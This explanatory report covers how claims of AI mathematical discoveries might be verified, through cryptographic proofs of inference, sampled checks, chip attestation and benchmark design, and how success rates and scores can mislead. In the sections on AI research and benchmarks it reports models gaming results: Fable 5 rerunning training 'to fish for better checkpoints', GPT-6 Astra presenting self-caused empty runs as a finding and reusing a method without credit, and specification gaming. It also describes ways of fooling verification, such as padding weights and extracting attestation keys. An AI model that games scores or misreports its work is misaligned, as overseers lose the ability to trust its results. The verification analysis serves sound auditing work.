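The savings grow with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices directly takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the comparison takes about 50 million. In a zero-knowledge version, the reader never sees the matrices. The laboratory proves that the two sides match and that the second matrix is part of the committed weights. It must fix the matrices before it learns *z*, or it could choose a wrong answer that happens to pass. In practice, *z* comes from hashing the earlier parts of the proof.

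A proof of inference shows only that a model computed a given output from a given input. If the input was "repeat the following argument" followed by a mathematician's complete proof, the laboratory could truthfully prove that its model had produced the theorem. The proof of inference is therefore of little use as evidence of discovery unless readers can see the input.

### From 13 billion to 400 billion parameters

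In 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, or weights, in 803 seconds, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one that takes 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor (GPU) to prove that Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, processed 4,096 tokens correctly. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and checking a proof takes 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Solberg recommends the system only for models with public weights.

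FlashProve does hide the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced it in November and suggested uses ranging from consumer products to checking whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI. Solberg reports that FlashProve has proved runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for any one token. On one high-end GPU, it handles about 111 tokens per second, in windows of 1,024 tokens. By default, each proof checks only the token that follows the window. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

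Both systems prove the computation of an integer version of the model, not the version that laboratories normally run. Language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. These proofs need exact whole numbers. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B gives a different most likely next token from the original at 13.7% of positions. For FlashProve, the rate is 6.8% or 9.4%, depending on the text.

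A single changed token can change everything that follows, so Anthropic couldn't use either system to prove the transcripts of its August run on the zeta function afterwards. It would have to start again with an integer version of Claude, which might not find the theorem. The loss of ability may be small. Solberg tested integer versions of two newer Qwen models on a set of school mathematics problems, and they scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. The loss could be larger in research mathematics, because a long argument has many more places where a model can make a mistake.

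The zeta run produced 31 million output tokens, which also shows how far these systems are from handling a frontier model that works for days. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per window, so proving every output token separately would keep one GPU busy for about nine years, or 1,000 GPUs for a little over three days. FlashProve also has an optional setting that checks every token in a stored reply, but with a looser test. If that setting ran at the same speed, one GPU could check the whole run in just over three days.

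Both estimates exclude the model's input and assume a context of at most 1,024 tokens. A subagent that made 53 tool calls probably needed far more. Sable has handled 16,384 tokens. The system that the startup Attestable announced in August has a limit of about 16,000, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Longer texts are difficult because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that part of the computation.

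Cost would rule out proving some runs but not others. If an overhead of 70 to 95 times applied to the whole bill, proving a run that cost $2,000 would cost at most $190,000, which a laboratory might pay for a famous theorem. Proving OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, which cost millions, could take hundreds of millions.

### Checking a random sample

A laboratory can save most of this effort by proving only part of the computation, as long as it doesn't know in advance which part. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the laboratory first commits to the values that pass between the model's layers, and a random choice then determines which layers it must prove. The experiments include one run of a 70-billion-parameter model.

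*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) goes further and requires no full proof of any layer. The laboratory commits to the value of every artificial neuron during the run. The checker picks a random neuron in the output and confirms that its value follows from the neurons that feed into it. The checker then picks one of those at random and repeats the test, layer by layer, back to the input. Testing isolated neurons didn't work as well, because a different model was often detectable only in the later layers.

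This takes milliseconds instead of minutes, and in experiments it resisted several attempts to forge the values. But the guarantee is weaker. The method is designed to catch a substitute model that behaves very differently from the committed one. It also reveals some of the model's internal values.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) checks samples of the ordinary floating-point run, with an allowance for rounding, and so avoids the integer version. If half the computation is wrong, each check has an even chance of missing it, so the probability that 105 checks all miss is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. The probability has to be this small because a dishonest company could keep making new commitments until the sample happened to miss the cheating. Song's design allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. The largest problem is speed. Even with fewer checks, the system took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion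 parameters.

Song's system is meant to catch companies that save money by secretly running a cheaper model. Sampling works well for this because the cheating affects much of the computation. But someone who wants to fake a discovery may need to insert only one sentence from an expert. At the default settings, a company could replace almost half the tokens in every reply and still pass, although it can choose stricter settings.

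Even exact checks would probably miss a short hint. Suppose a checker tests 1,000 random tokens from the 31 million in the zeta run. If 1% of the tokens came from another source, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. But if an expert wrote a 50-token hint and the laboratory passed it off as the model's own reasoning, the chance of catching it is about 1 in 620.

An auditor with access to the weights can use a simpler method, described in *TOPLOC* (2025). The auditor reruns the model and compares its internal values with a summary saved during the original run. The summary takes only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and in tests the method detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision. For a hidden model, however, the public would have to trust the auditor.

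### Trusting the chip

Attestation is much faster than a cryptographic proof because nobody has to prove each step of the computation. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip. When a protected program starts, the chip computes the program's hash and signs a report containing it. The hardware also prevents the machine's operator from reading or changing the program's memory. Readers check the signature using the manufacturer's public certificate and compare the hash with that of a program they have inspected.

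The attestation report covers the model too if the program hashes the weights as it loads them and compares the hash with the published commitment. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), a survey posted on GitHub, lists a commercial product, Tinfoil Modelwrap, that links the commitment and the attestation. It describes NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell chips as the practical way to run such a system. According to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), GPUs with this protection can run language models with modest overhead, so a run lasting several days is feasible.

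As Song points out, attestation shifts trust to the chip maker's keys and software, and to the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Anyone who steals an attestation key can sign a report about a run that never happened. In 2018 researchers extracted these keys from Intel processors with an attack called Foreshadow. In 2025 another group did so with an attack called TEE.fail, which tapped the memory connections of an up-to-date server using less than $1,000 of equipment.

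A laboratory trying to prove its own claim is unusually well placed to carry out such an attack, because it may own the machine and can spend months alone with it. It could use a machine in someone else's building instead, but then the building's owner might steal the weights if the protection failed. Either way, one side has to accept the risk that the hardware is insecure. A laboratory with a reputation to protect may well decide that forging a report isn't worth it, but governments have more resources and perhaps stronger motives. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways of overseeing deployed AI models and judged none adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

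Secure hardware can also host an audit in which the laboratory supplies secret weights and the auditor supplies secret questions, and neither sees the other's material. A system called AFTUNE records what happens while a company adapts or runs a model, then rechecks sampled parts of that computation inside secure hardware. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) gives AFTUNE's overhead as 14% to 83%, far below that of a full cryptographic proof.

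### A complete demonstration

A laboratory could combine these techniques with the Lean checks that mathematicians already use. Each step below blocks a different way of cheating.

1. Outside mathematicians write 500 new problems as Lean challenge files and publish a hash of each file. The laboratory can't supply a conveniently weak statement, and it can't start work on problems it hasn't seen.
2. The laboratory publishes a commitment to the weights, the program that will run them, the prompt, and the limits on time and computing. After this, it can't switch to another model or add a hint for a particular problem.
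3. A public random number selects 50 problems. Everyone agrees beforehand which number will count, such as the one that a public service will issue at noon the next day, so the laboratory can't steer the choice towards problems it has already solved. The mathematicians release the 50 files, and anyone can compare them with the hashes.
4. Attested machines with no outside network connection load the weights, confirm that they match the commitment, and work on the problems. Experts and other models can't send help, and the model can't look up a published proof. Lean and Mathlib have to be on the machines already.
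5. For each problem, the hardware signs a report that includes the start and finish times and a hash of everything the model wrote. The laboratory can't replace the output with a proof written elsewhere.
6. The laboratory publishes all 50 reports and outputs by a deadline, and a missing report counts as a failure. It can't show only its successes.
7. Anyone can run comparator on each Lean proof and its original challenge file, using several kernels. This blocks altered definitions, extra axioms and proofs that exploit a bug in one kernel.

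The random draw limits the damage if some of the problems leak to the laboratory. If a mathematician friendly to the laboratory revealed ten of the 500 problems, a draw of 50 would include one of them on average. An existing public list would take less work to prepare, but the laboratory could already have spent months on it. It could also have trained the model on any proofs it found, and the commitment would then cover weights that already contained the answers.

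Publishing the proofs also reveals how the model solved the problems. To avoid that, the laboratory could replace the last step with zero-knowledge proofs that the theorems have valid proofs. In *microLean and macroLean*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found this approach workable but limited by current tools.

Secret repetition is harder to prevent than the other kinds of cheating. The laboratory could run the whole test on ten groups of machines and publish the best set of reports. To prevent this, it could agree to use the public random number to make all of the model's random choices, as Sable does with a number that the customer supplies. Every repetition would then give the same output if the arithmetic were exact, but rounding differences in floating-point arithmetic could still make two runs give different outputs. A short deadline would stop one group of machines from making many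 attempts, but it would not stop many groups from working at once.

Larger runs are also harder to attest. A test that allowed about as much computing per problem as OpenAI used in October might need only a modest number of machines. For a run as large as the one that produced the first Fermat proof, a laboratory would have to protect every machine and the connections between them, because an attacker would need only one weak point.

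The laboratory could rely less on the hardware by recording enough of the computation for later spot checks like Song's. Someone who forged an attestation would then also have to supply a computation that passed those checks.

### What would remain unproved

Even if every step worked, readers would not know whether the prompt contained human help unless the laboratory disclosed this. Committing to the prompt before the draw prevents the laboratory from including a hint written for a problem it sees only afterwards. But the prompt could contain a hundred pages of advice from leading mathematicians on which methods to try. This is a legitimate way to use a model, but the result would be evidence about the model and the advice together. The laboratory can let readers see any such help by publishing the prompt with the results.

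It is much harder to establish how the model was trained. The commitment fixes the weights but doesn't show how the laboratory obtained them. Experts might have written thousands of worked solutions for the model to learn from, including methods they had never published. The model's performance on new problems would still be real, but those solutions would undermine a claim that it had developed the methods by itself. Cryptographic proofs about training also exist, but *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports results only for models of up to 13 billion parameters and tests of 512 tokens.

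The demonstration also wouldn't show that the committed model was the laboratory's strongest. A laboratory that wanted to appear less advanced could commit to an older model. A proof of inference wouldn't show how large the model was either. *Hollow-LLM Attack* describes how to pad a small model with weights that do no useful work and still produce valid proofs for the larger size.

The commitment would still be useful after the test, however. If the laboratory later released the model, it could use the commitment to show that customers were getting the weights that had solved the problems. OpenAI could have used one to show whether the internal version of Astra that produced its ten August results was the model it later sold.

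## How much ability does a list of solved problems show?

A published proof shows that a model can solve such a problem at least once, provided the model really did produce it. *About FrontierMath*, by the research group Epoch AI, calls results like the disproof of the unit distance conjecture an "existence proof" that AI can do important research mathematics. The proof does not show how often the model solves problems like that one, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on it, or whether it can do equally hard work of other kinds, which matters to anyone trying to predict its effects. The best evidence about reliability comes from the problems the model failed to solve, which laboratories have less reason to publish.

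### Counting the failures

A laboratory could publish the same 20 solutions whether its model tried 4,000 problems and solved 0.5% of them or tried 40 and solved half. A 0.5% success rate is too low to plan a project around, but 50% would be extraordinary for open problems.

For its October release, OpenAI gave the number of attempts as well as the results. The model tried about 4,000 problems and produced solutions or progress on 372, a rate of 9.3%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI soon withdrew three papers and repaired 14 others. Even if each withdrawn paper had been the only one on its problem, the rate would fall only to 9.2%.

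The definition of success matters more. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, which is 5.9% of all the problems it tried. For another 27% of the 372, it claims to have solved only special cases. Counting papers instead of problems makes the total look much larger. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, described the release as 722 manuscripts that each solved an open problem, which is nearly twice the actual 372 problems.

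Leech and colleagues also note that OpenAI earlier reported a 45% success rate. The rate depends on which problems a company includes, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean that the model got worse.

Failed attempts also add to the cost of each success. If they took as long as the average result, for which OpenAI reported three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, the 4,000 attempts used about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each problem with a result. Leech and colleagues very roughly price three hours at $100 to $1,000, so each success would have cost about $1,100 to $11,000, which is still cheap for an open problem. This estimate leaves out at least one of the most famous results, a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, because OpenAI said it did not come from the standard procedure.

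OpenAI did not say how many attempts its ten August results took, as Willison complained at the time. A commenter on an article in the newsletter Understanding AI cited a remark by OpenAI's Noam Brown that the company had tried other problems without success, including the Millennium problems, and guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures OpenAI tried. At those rates, ten successes would mean 200 to 1,000 attempts. If each attempt cost $2,000, the ten results would have cost between $400,000 and $2 million, not the $20,000 a reader might calculate from the successes alone.

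Readers can check the October results themselves, but they have to take the figure of 4,000 on trust. If a laboratory with OpenAI's record left out half its failures, its apparent success rate would rise from 9.3% to 17%, and every published proof would still compile.

### Would the model succeed again?

A laboratory can also run its model many times on one problem. If the model has a 2% chance of success on each run, the chance that it fails on all of 100 separate runs is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so it has about an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once. An outsider who sees only the successful run might wrongly think the model solves such problems easily.

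According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of the October results. Expert coaching during the run therefore probably doesn't explain most of them. The statement doesn't show how many times OpenAI used each prompt or whether the model would succeed again with the same prompt.

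Even if OpenAI ran the model once per problem, very different models could have an overall solve rate of 9.3%. One model might solve the same 372 problems every time and none of the others. Another might have a 9.3% chance of solving each problem on every run. Both would solve about the same number on the first run, but the table shows how much their totals would differ after more runs.

| If OpenAI ran the same 4,000 problems again | Same 372 problems every time | 9.3% chance on every problem |
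|---|---|---|
| Earlier successes repeated on the second run | 372 | About 35 |
| New successes on the second run | 0 | About 337 |
| Total solved after ten runs | 372 | About 2,490 |

The real model is presumably somewhere in between. Where it lies matters because more computing would solve nothing new in one case and most of the list in the other. Repeated runs on even 50 of the problems would show this much better than proofs of another 50 theorems.

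Some of the 372 results also depend on others, so they aren't all separate pieces of evidence. For example, OpenAI's paper on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release. Four other papers cite the one on the zeta function. The list can therefore grow or shrink by several entries because of a single breakthrough or mistake.

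### Who chose the problems?

A high success rate means little if the problems were easy, and open problems aren't always hard. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that when Bloom built his site of Erdős problems, he hoped modern techniques would solve many of the more obscure ones and leave a core of difficult ones. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, the site changed the status of 111 problems from open to solved, including some that mathematicians had solved years earlier. A laboratory that searched such a list for easy targets could truthfully announce that its model had solved problems open for half a century, even if hardly anyone had tried them.

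Leech and colleagues count 90 of OpenAI's October problems in a "top 500" of open problems. AI models produced that ranking by comparing problems in pairs, and ProofAtlas warns in *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) that it is not an expert consensus. If OpenAI's model tried all 500, it got results on 18% of them, about twice its overall rate. If it tried fewer, the rate was higher. So it doesn't seem to have succeeded mainly on unimportant problems. But an important problem isn't necessarily hard, and the ranking lists some closely related problems separately, so one result can account for several of the 90.

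Success on a problem named beforehand is stronger evidence. Suppose there are 1,000 famous open problems and two models, a weak one that can solve 1% of them and a strong one that can solve half. If a laboratory tries all 1,000 and announces whatever works, it will almost certainly have something to announce with either model, so a single announced success is almost no evidence of which model it has. But if everyone had agreed in advance to watch one problem, the weak model would have a 1% chance of solving it and the strong model a 50% chance, so success would be 50 times as likely with the strong model.

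Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, makes this argument about the Riemann hypothesis. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he calls the problem "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and says people had called it that over the past three decades. He concedes that with earlier results, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Forecasters had not expected this one to be easy. In July they estimated that a proof would come in the 2040s, and a week before it came their estimate was still 2035.

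Yudkowsky wrote this after the proof, and a different famous problem might have impressed people just as much. If any of the six Millennium problems still open at the start of 2026 would have counted, the weak model's chance of solving at least one rises from 1% to about 6%. That weakens the argument a little, but 6% is still far from the near-certainty when a laboratory can choose from 1,000 problems afterwards. A bigger limitation is that the Riemann proof is one success, and Alpöge guided Claude towards it. The proof is excellent evidence of what the two could do together, but it doesn't give a success rate for Claude.

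A ranked list of open problems can set the problems in advance and show what share of them were solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. Although djbinder published the ranking after the results, mathematicians had chosen which problems to write about long before AI could solve them, so a laboratory could not easily have influenced the ranking.

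Most of the AI results were general arguments, which is some evidence against the suspicion that AI is mainly good at searching for counterexamples. In the analysis, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same proportion of counterexamples in the October release, 78 out of 372.

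djbinder's count covers the whole field, including work by people with heavy AI help. A problem also counts as solved if one laboratory succeeds after several others have failed. The count is strong evidence that AI has become very good at famous problems, but it can't be used as the success rate of any one model.

### Does the skill carry over to other work?

There is some evidence that these models can carry ideas between distant parts of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer writes that OpenAI's model used his favourite trick in solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. An AI that had only memorised where each method belongs would be unlikely to use the trick in both solutions.

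Skill at mathematics is a less reliable guide to skill at other technical work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematics benchmarks but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. The gap was only three points, but a reader judging from mathematics alone would have expected GPT-6 Astra to lead.

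Inventing a new way to train AI models is a much harder test of transfer. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an Epoch AI experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to beat a strong existing method for improving a language model after its main training. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a technique from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. In that technique, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

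Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%, which apparently came from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, although Alpöge had used it to find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Finding that counterexample therefore did not mean that Fable 5 could do equally original work in AI research, at least on this task.

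Both models also tried to make their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance between runs, so the best of many will look good even if the method is useless. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). A laboratory that reports only its model's best run misleads readers in a similar way.

Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but stopped after several bad experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that the models struggle both to come up with ideas and to carry them out.

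Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In October it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) calls this "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

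In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. In mathematics, Lean can reject an incorrect proof that a model rates highly, but no such check exists for a badly chosen research question.

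### If a computer can test it, can AI master it?

Yudkowsky draws a more worrying conclusion from the Riemann proof. He thinks the methods behind it should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". A laboratory can train a model on any task where a computer can score the answers, by rewarding answers that score well. AI research includes many such tasks, since researchers can test whether a new training method produces a better model. If he is right, models that are good at proofs will soon be good at improving AI.

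Some evidence supports this. In one contest with a clear score, entrants train a network to recognise small images with 94% accuracy on a single GPU as quickly as possible. According to the LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable holds the record, though it also stands out for exploiting the wording of the task. The company Prime Intellect found large differences between models on another task of this kind, but none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Hong and colleagues likewise found that models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work.

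But Epoch's training task had a clear score too, so a clear score can't be enough. The quality of the test also matters. Lean's kernel returns the same result for a proof however many times a model submits it. A training run is expensive, so a model gets fewer chances to learn from its mistakes, and the score is partly luck, so a model can more easily do well by chance. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore most convincing for the parts of AI research with cheap and precise tests, such as making code run faster, and weaker for choosing which ideas deserve an expensive experiment.

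A model can still speed up AI research a great deal without doing all of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR. METR estimated that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. This fits with Epoch's findings, since a model that can't invent a training method alone can still write the code and run the experiments for someone who can.

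Epoch's results may also soon be out of date. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. The unreleased models behind the autumn's theorems may already be better at inventing training methods than the public models Epoch tested, but only the laboratories can currently test this.

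## How do such results compare with benchmark scores?

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answered correctly, so it includes the failures that a list of solved problems leaves out. But the score also depends on whether the model had seen the questions before, how many versions the company tried, what software ran the test and who marked the answers. Outsiders can't check the effect of these factors by repeating the test, because they don't have the model.

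### How a score can mislead

If the answers were in a model's training data, its score partly measures memory. This probably happened in Epoch AI's experiment on inventing training methods, where GPT-6 Astra partly recreated an existing human method.

Testers can reduce this risk by keeping their questions secret. ARC Prize, which runs a contest based on puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, reports top scores only on private or semi-private questions, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). But outsiders can't find mistakes in questions they can't see. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of several hundred expert-level mathematics problems, is private apart from a few examples. Digital Applied (2026) reported that a revised version corrected 135 problems and removed twelve, and that the errors seemed to have caused correct answers to be marked wrong. A Lean proof is checked without an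 answer key, so it can't be marked wrong because of an error in one.

A company may also have access to benchmark problems and solutions that its rivals and readers can't see. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and has some of its problems and solutions. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises a score of 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4. The access doesn't show that OpenAI trained its models on the problems, but readers can't tell how much it contributed to the score, if anything.

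Even without seeing a test's questions, companies can tune a model to it by entering many versions and publishing the best score. On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions there before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would still be about 20 points above the average.

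The choice of harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can matter even more. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to decide which notes to keep. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other. With less reasoning effort, the score on the standard harness fell as low as 17.5%. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

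OpenAI put the 99.9% on its launch page, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised it for that. The higher score is still legitimate. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued that the official harness understated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, one for comparing models under equal conditions and one for what a model can do with its maker's own tools. Comparing one company's score on the first with another's on the second is misleading.

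Developers who grade their own tests can also choose an easier standard. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a test of a system called Ansatz on ten research problems that experts had already used to grade other systems. For Ansatz, a language model compared the final statements with the published answers and didn't review the proofs, so a system could pass with a correct answer and a faulty proof.

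### One success or every time?

Even an honestly obtained score can be a poor measure of reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary benchmarks measure the most a model can do (its ceiling) and obscure what it does every time (its floor). Its 544 questions are ones that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

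The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. With four tries at each of a question's four variants, they always got at least one of the 16 answers right. But the chance that all 16 were right averaged only 85.8%. If a model had the same 97% chance on every try, it would get all 16 right just 61% of the time, so the failures must cluster on particular questions.

These figures don't show how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Individual people were right on 91% of the original questions, so the best models seem to be more accurate than a typical person on a single try.

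A published proof reflects a model's best performance even more than a benchmark score does. It resembles a score that counts a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts is right, except that readers don't know how many attempts there were, and the laboratory can choose the problem after seeing which ones its model solved. No number of published proofs can show what the model does reliably, because a failed attempt produces nothing to check.

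The table compares a typical benchmark score with a typical machine-checkable result.

| | Benchmark score | Machine-checkable result |
|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider check it without the model? | No. Someone with access has to run the test | Yes, but only that the result is correct, not who produced it |
| Can the model have memorised it? | Yes, if the questions or answers leaked | Not if the problem was really open, though an overlooked solution may exist |
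| Does it give a success rate? | Yes, for those questions and that harness | No, unless the laboratory also reports its failures |
| Does it cover ordinary work? | Some benchmarks do | Rarely |
| Does it expose failures? | Yes, at least as a total | No |
| What does it cost to check? | The price of running the model again, which was about $17,000 to $50,000 for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Often minutes or hours of computing, plus a careful reading of the statement |

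### First Proof

Several groups have tried to combine the strengths of machine-checkable results and benchmarks. The organisers of First Proof wanted problems that people had already solved but that were new to every model. In February 2026 they publicly posted ten questions from their own research. Each had a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online. They kept the answers encrypted until 13 February, so nobody trying the questions before then could look up a solution.

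OpenAI entered a model it was still training. An early version solved two of the problems, and OpenAI estimated that later versions solved at least three more. The company first thought its answer to problem 2 was probably right, then conceded that it was wrong. For some problems, staff picked the best of a few attempts. They sometimes suggested strategies that had looked promising earlier, or asked the model to clarify a proof after an expert commented on it.

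Silicon Reckoner, in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, objected that such input was strictly against the project's rules. The organisers' own paper was less strict, asking participants "ideally" to share a complete transcript, and the organisers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules. OpenAI disclosed the help, but its five likely successes came from several versions of a model and the people working with them, so these results can't be compared with one model's score on a single attempt.

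The organisers found some of the entries almost impossible to check and sometimes had trouble telling how much of the work AI had done on its own, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. They therefore ran the tests themselves for the second batch, in June. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how each of four systems had 24 hours to solve ten new problems without human help. Thirty specialists then graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, but none made substantial progress on a question in metric geometry.

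The referees often found that a solution covered the routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones, and a proof checker such as Lean would have rejected those proofs. But Lean would have accepted several solutions to one problem that, the referees noticed, closely followed an earlier paper without giving proper credit, in places line by line and down to its labels.

First Proof (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36 in the third batch, in October. ProofCouncil, a harness that calls Astra and other models many times, solved nine for $1,888, so the two extra answers cost over $900 each. The organisers had introduced negative marks to discourage wrong answers. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five problems and solved three of the other five, according to the scores in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical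 Discovery*. A system built on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that First Proof relies on referees' subjective judgements, that experts have to repeat the work for every new system, and that the problems may be too easy for current AI. Ten problems are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample, seven correct answers would be compatible with a true success rate between about 35% and 93%. Anthropic and OpenAI have donated to the project, although blind grading makes it hard for a referee to favour a donor.

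The stricter rules also excluded unreleased models. From the second batch on, the organisers tested only systems built on publicly available models, so that others could use the same systems. Scientific American reported that companies' internal efforts had vastly outperformed their public models in the first batch. First Proof's evidence about unreleased models therefore comes only from the first batch, in which nobody independently controlled how the companies used those models.

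### Problems that someone else fixed in advance

In 1991, RSA began a factoring challenge by publishing a list of numbers of increasing size. Anyone who factored one could prove it by multiplying the factors together, so the challenge needed no referees. Everyone could also see which numbers remained unfactored, and successes could be publicly compared by size. But the challenge gave no success rate, because nobody had to say how often they had tried or how much computing they had used.

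Epoch AI has extended the idea to research mathematics in FrontierMath: Open Problems. The solution to each problem is an object, such as a graph or an algorithm, that a program can test. Epoch AI typically runs leading companies' new models four times on each problem, and a mathematician confirms any solution the program accepts. Mantell and Stewart reported that AI had solved three of the 50 problems by the end of July.

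The checking programs are less reliable than multiplication. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Epoch AI removed two problems in July because their programs would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. Epoch AI also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. Its programs can confirm a solution but not that none exists, so a model that correctly concluded a problem had no such solution would get no credit.

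OpenAI is the only company that has bought access to these checking programs, according to Epoch AI. This is less worrying than its access to the original FrontierMath problems, because a checker for an open problem contains no answer to copy. OpenAI could use a checker to test millions of guesses, but a guess that passed might still settle the problem.

Most open problems call for a proof instead of an object. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures is a public library of such problems already stated in Lean. A laboratory that uses one of these statements can't quietly prove something easier. But readers still have to check what each entry covers, since the library splits some problems into parts and includes easier variants. For example, an AI agent resolved nine of the 353 Erdős statements in the library, but Adamczewski and Bloom found that those nine belong to seven problems, only four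 of which were unambiguously solved.

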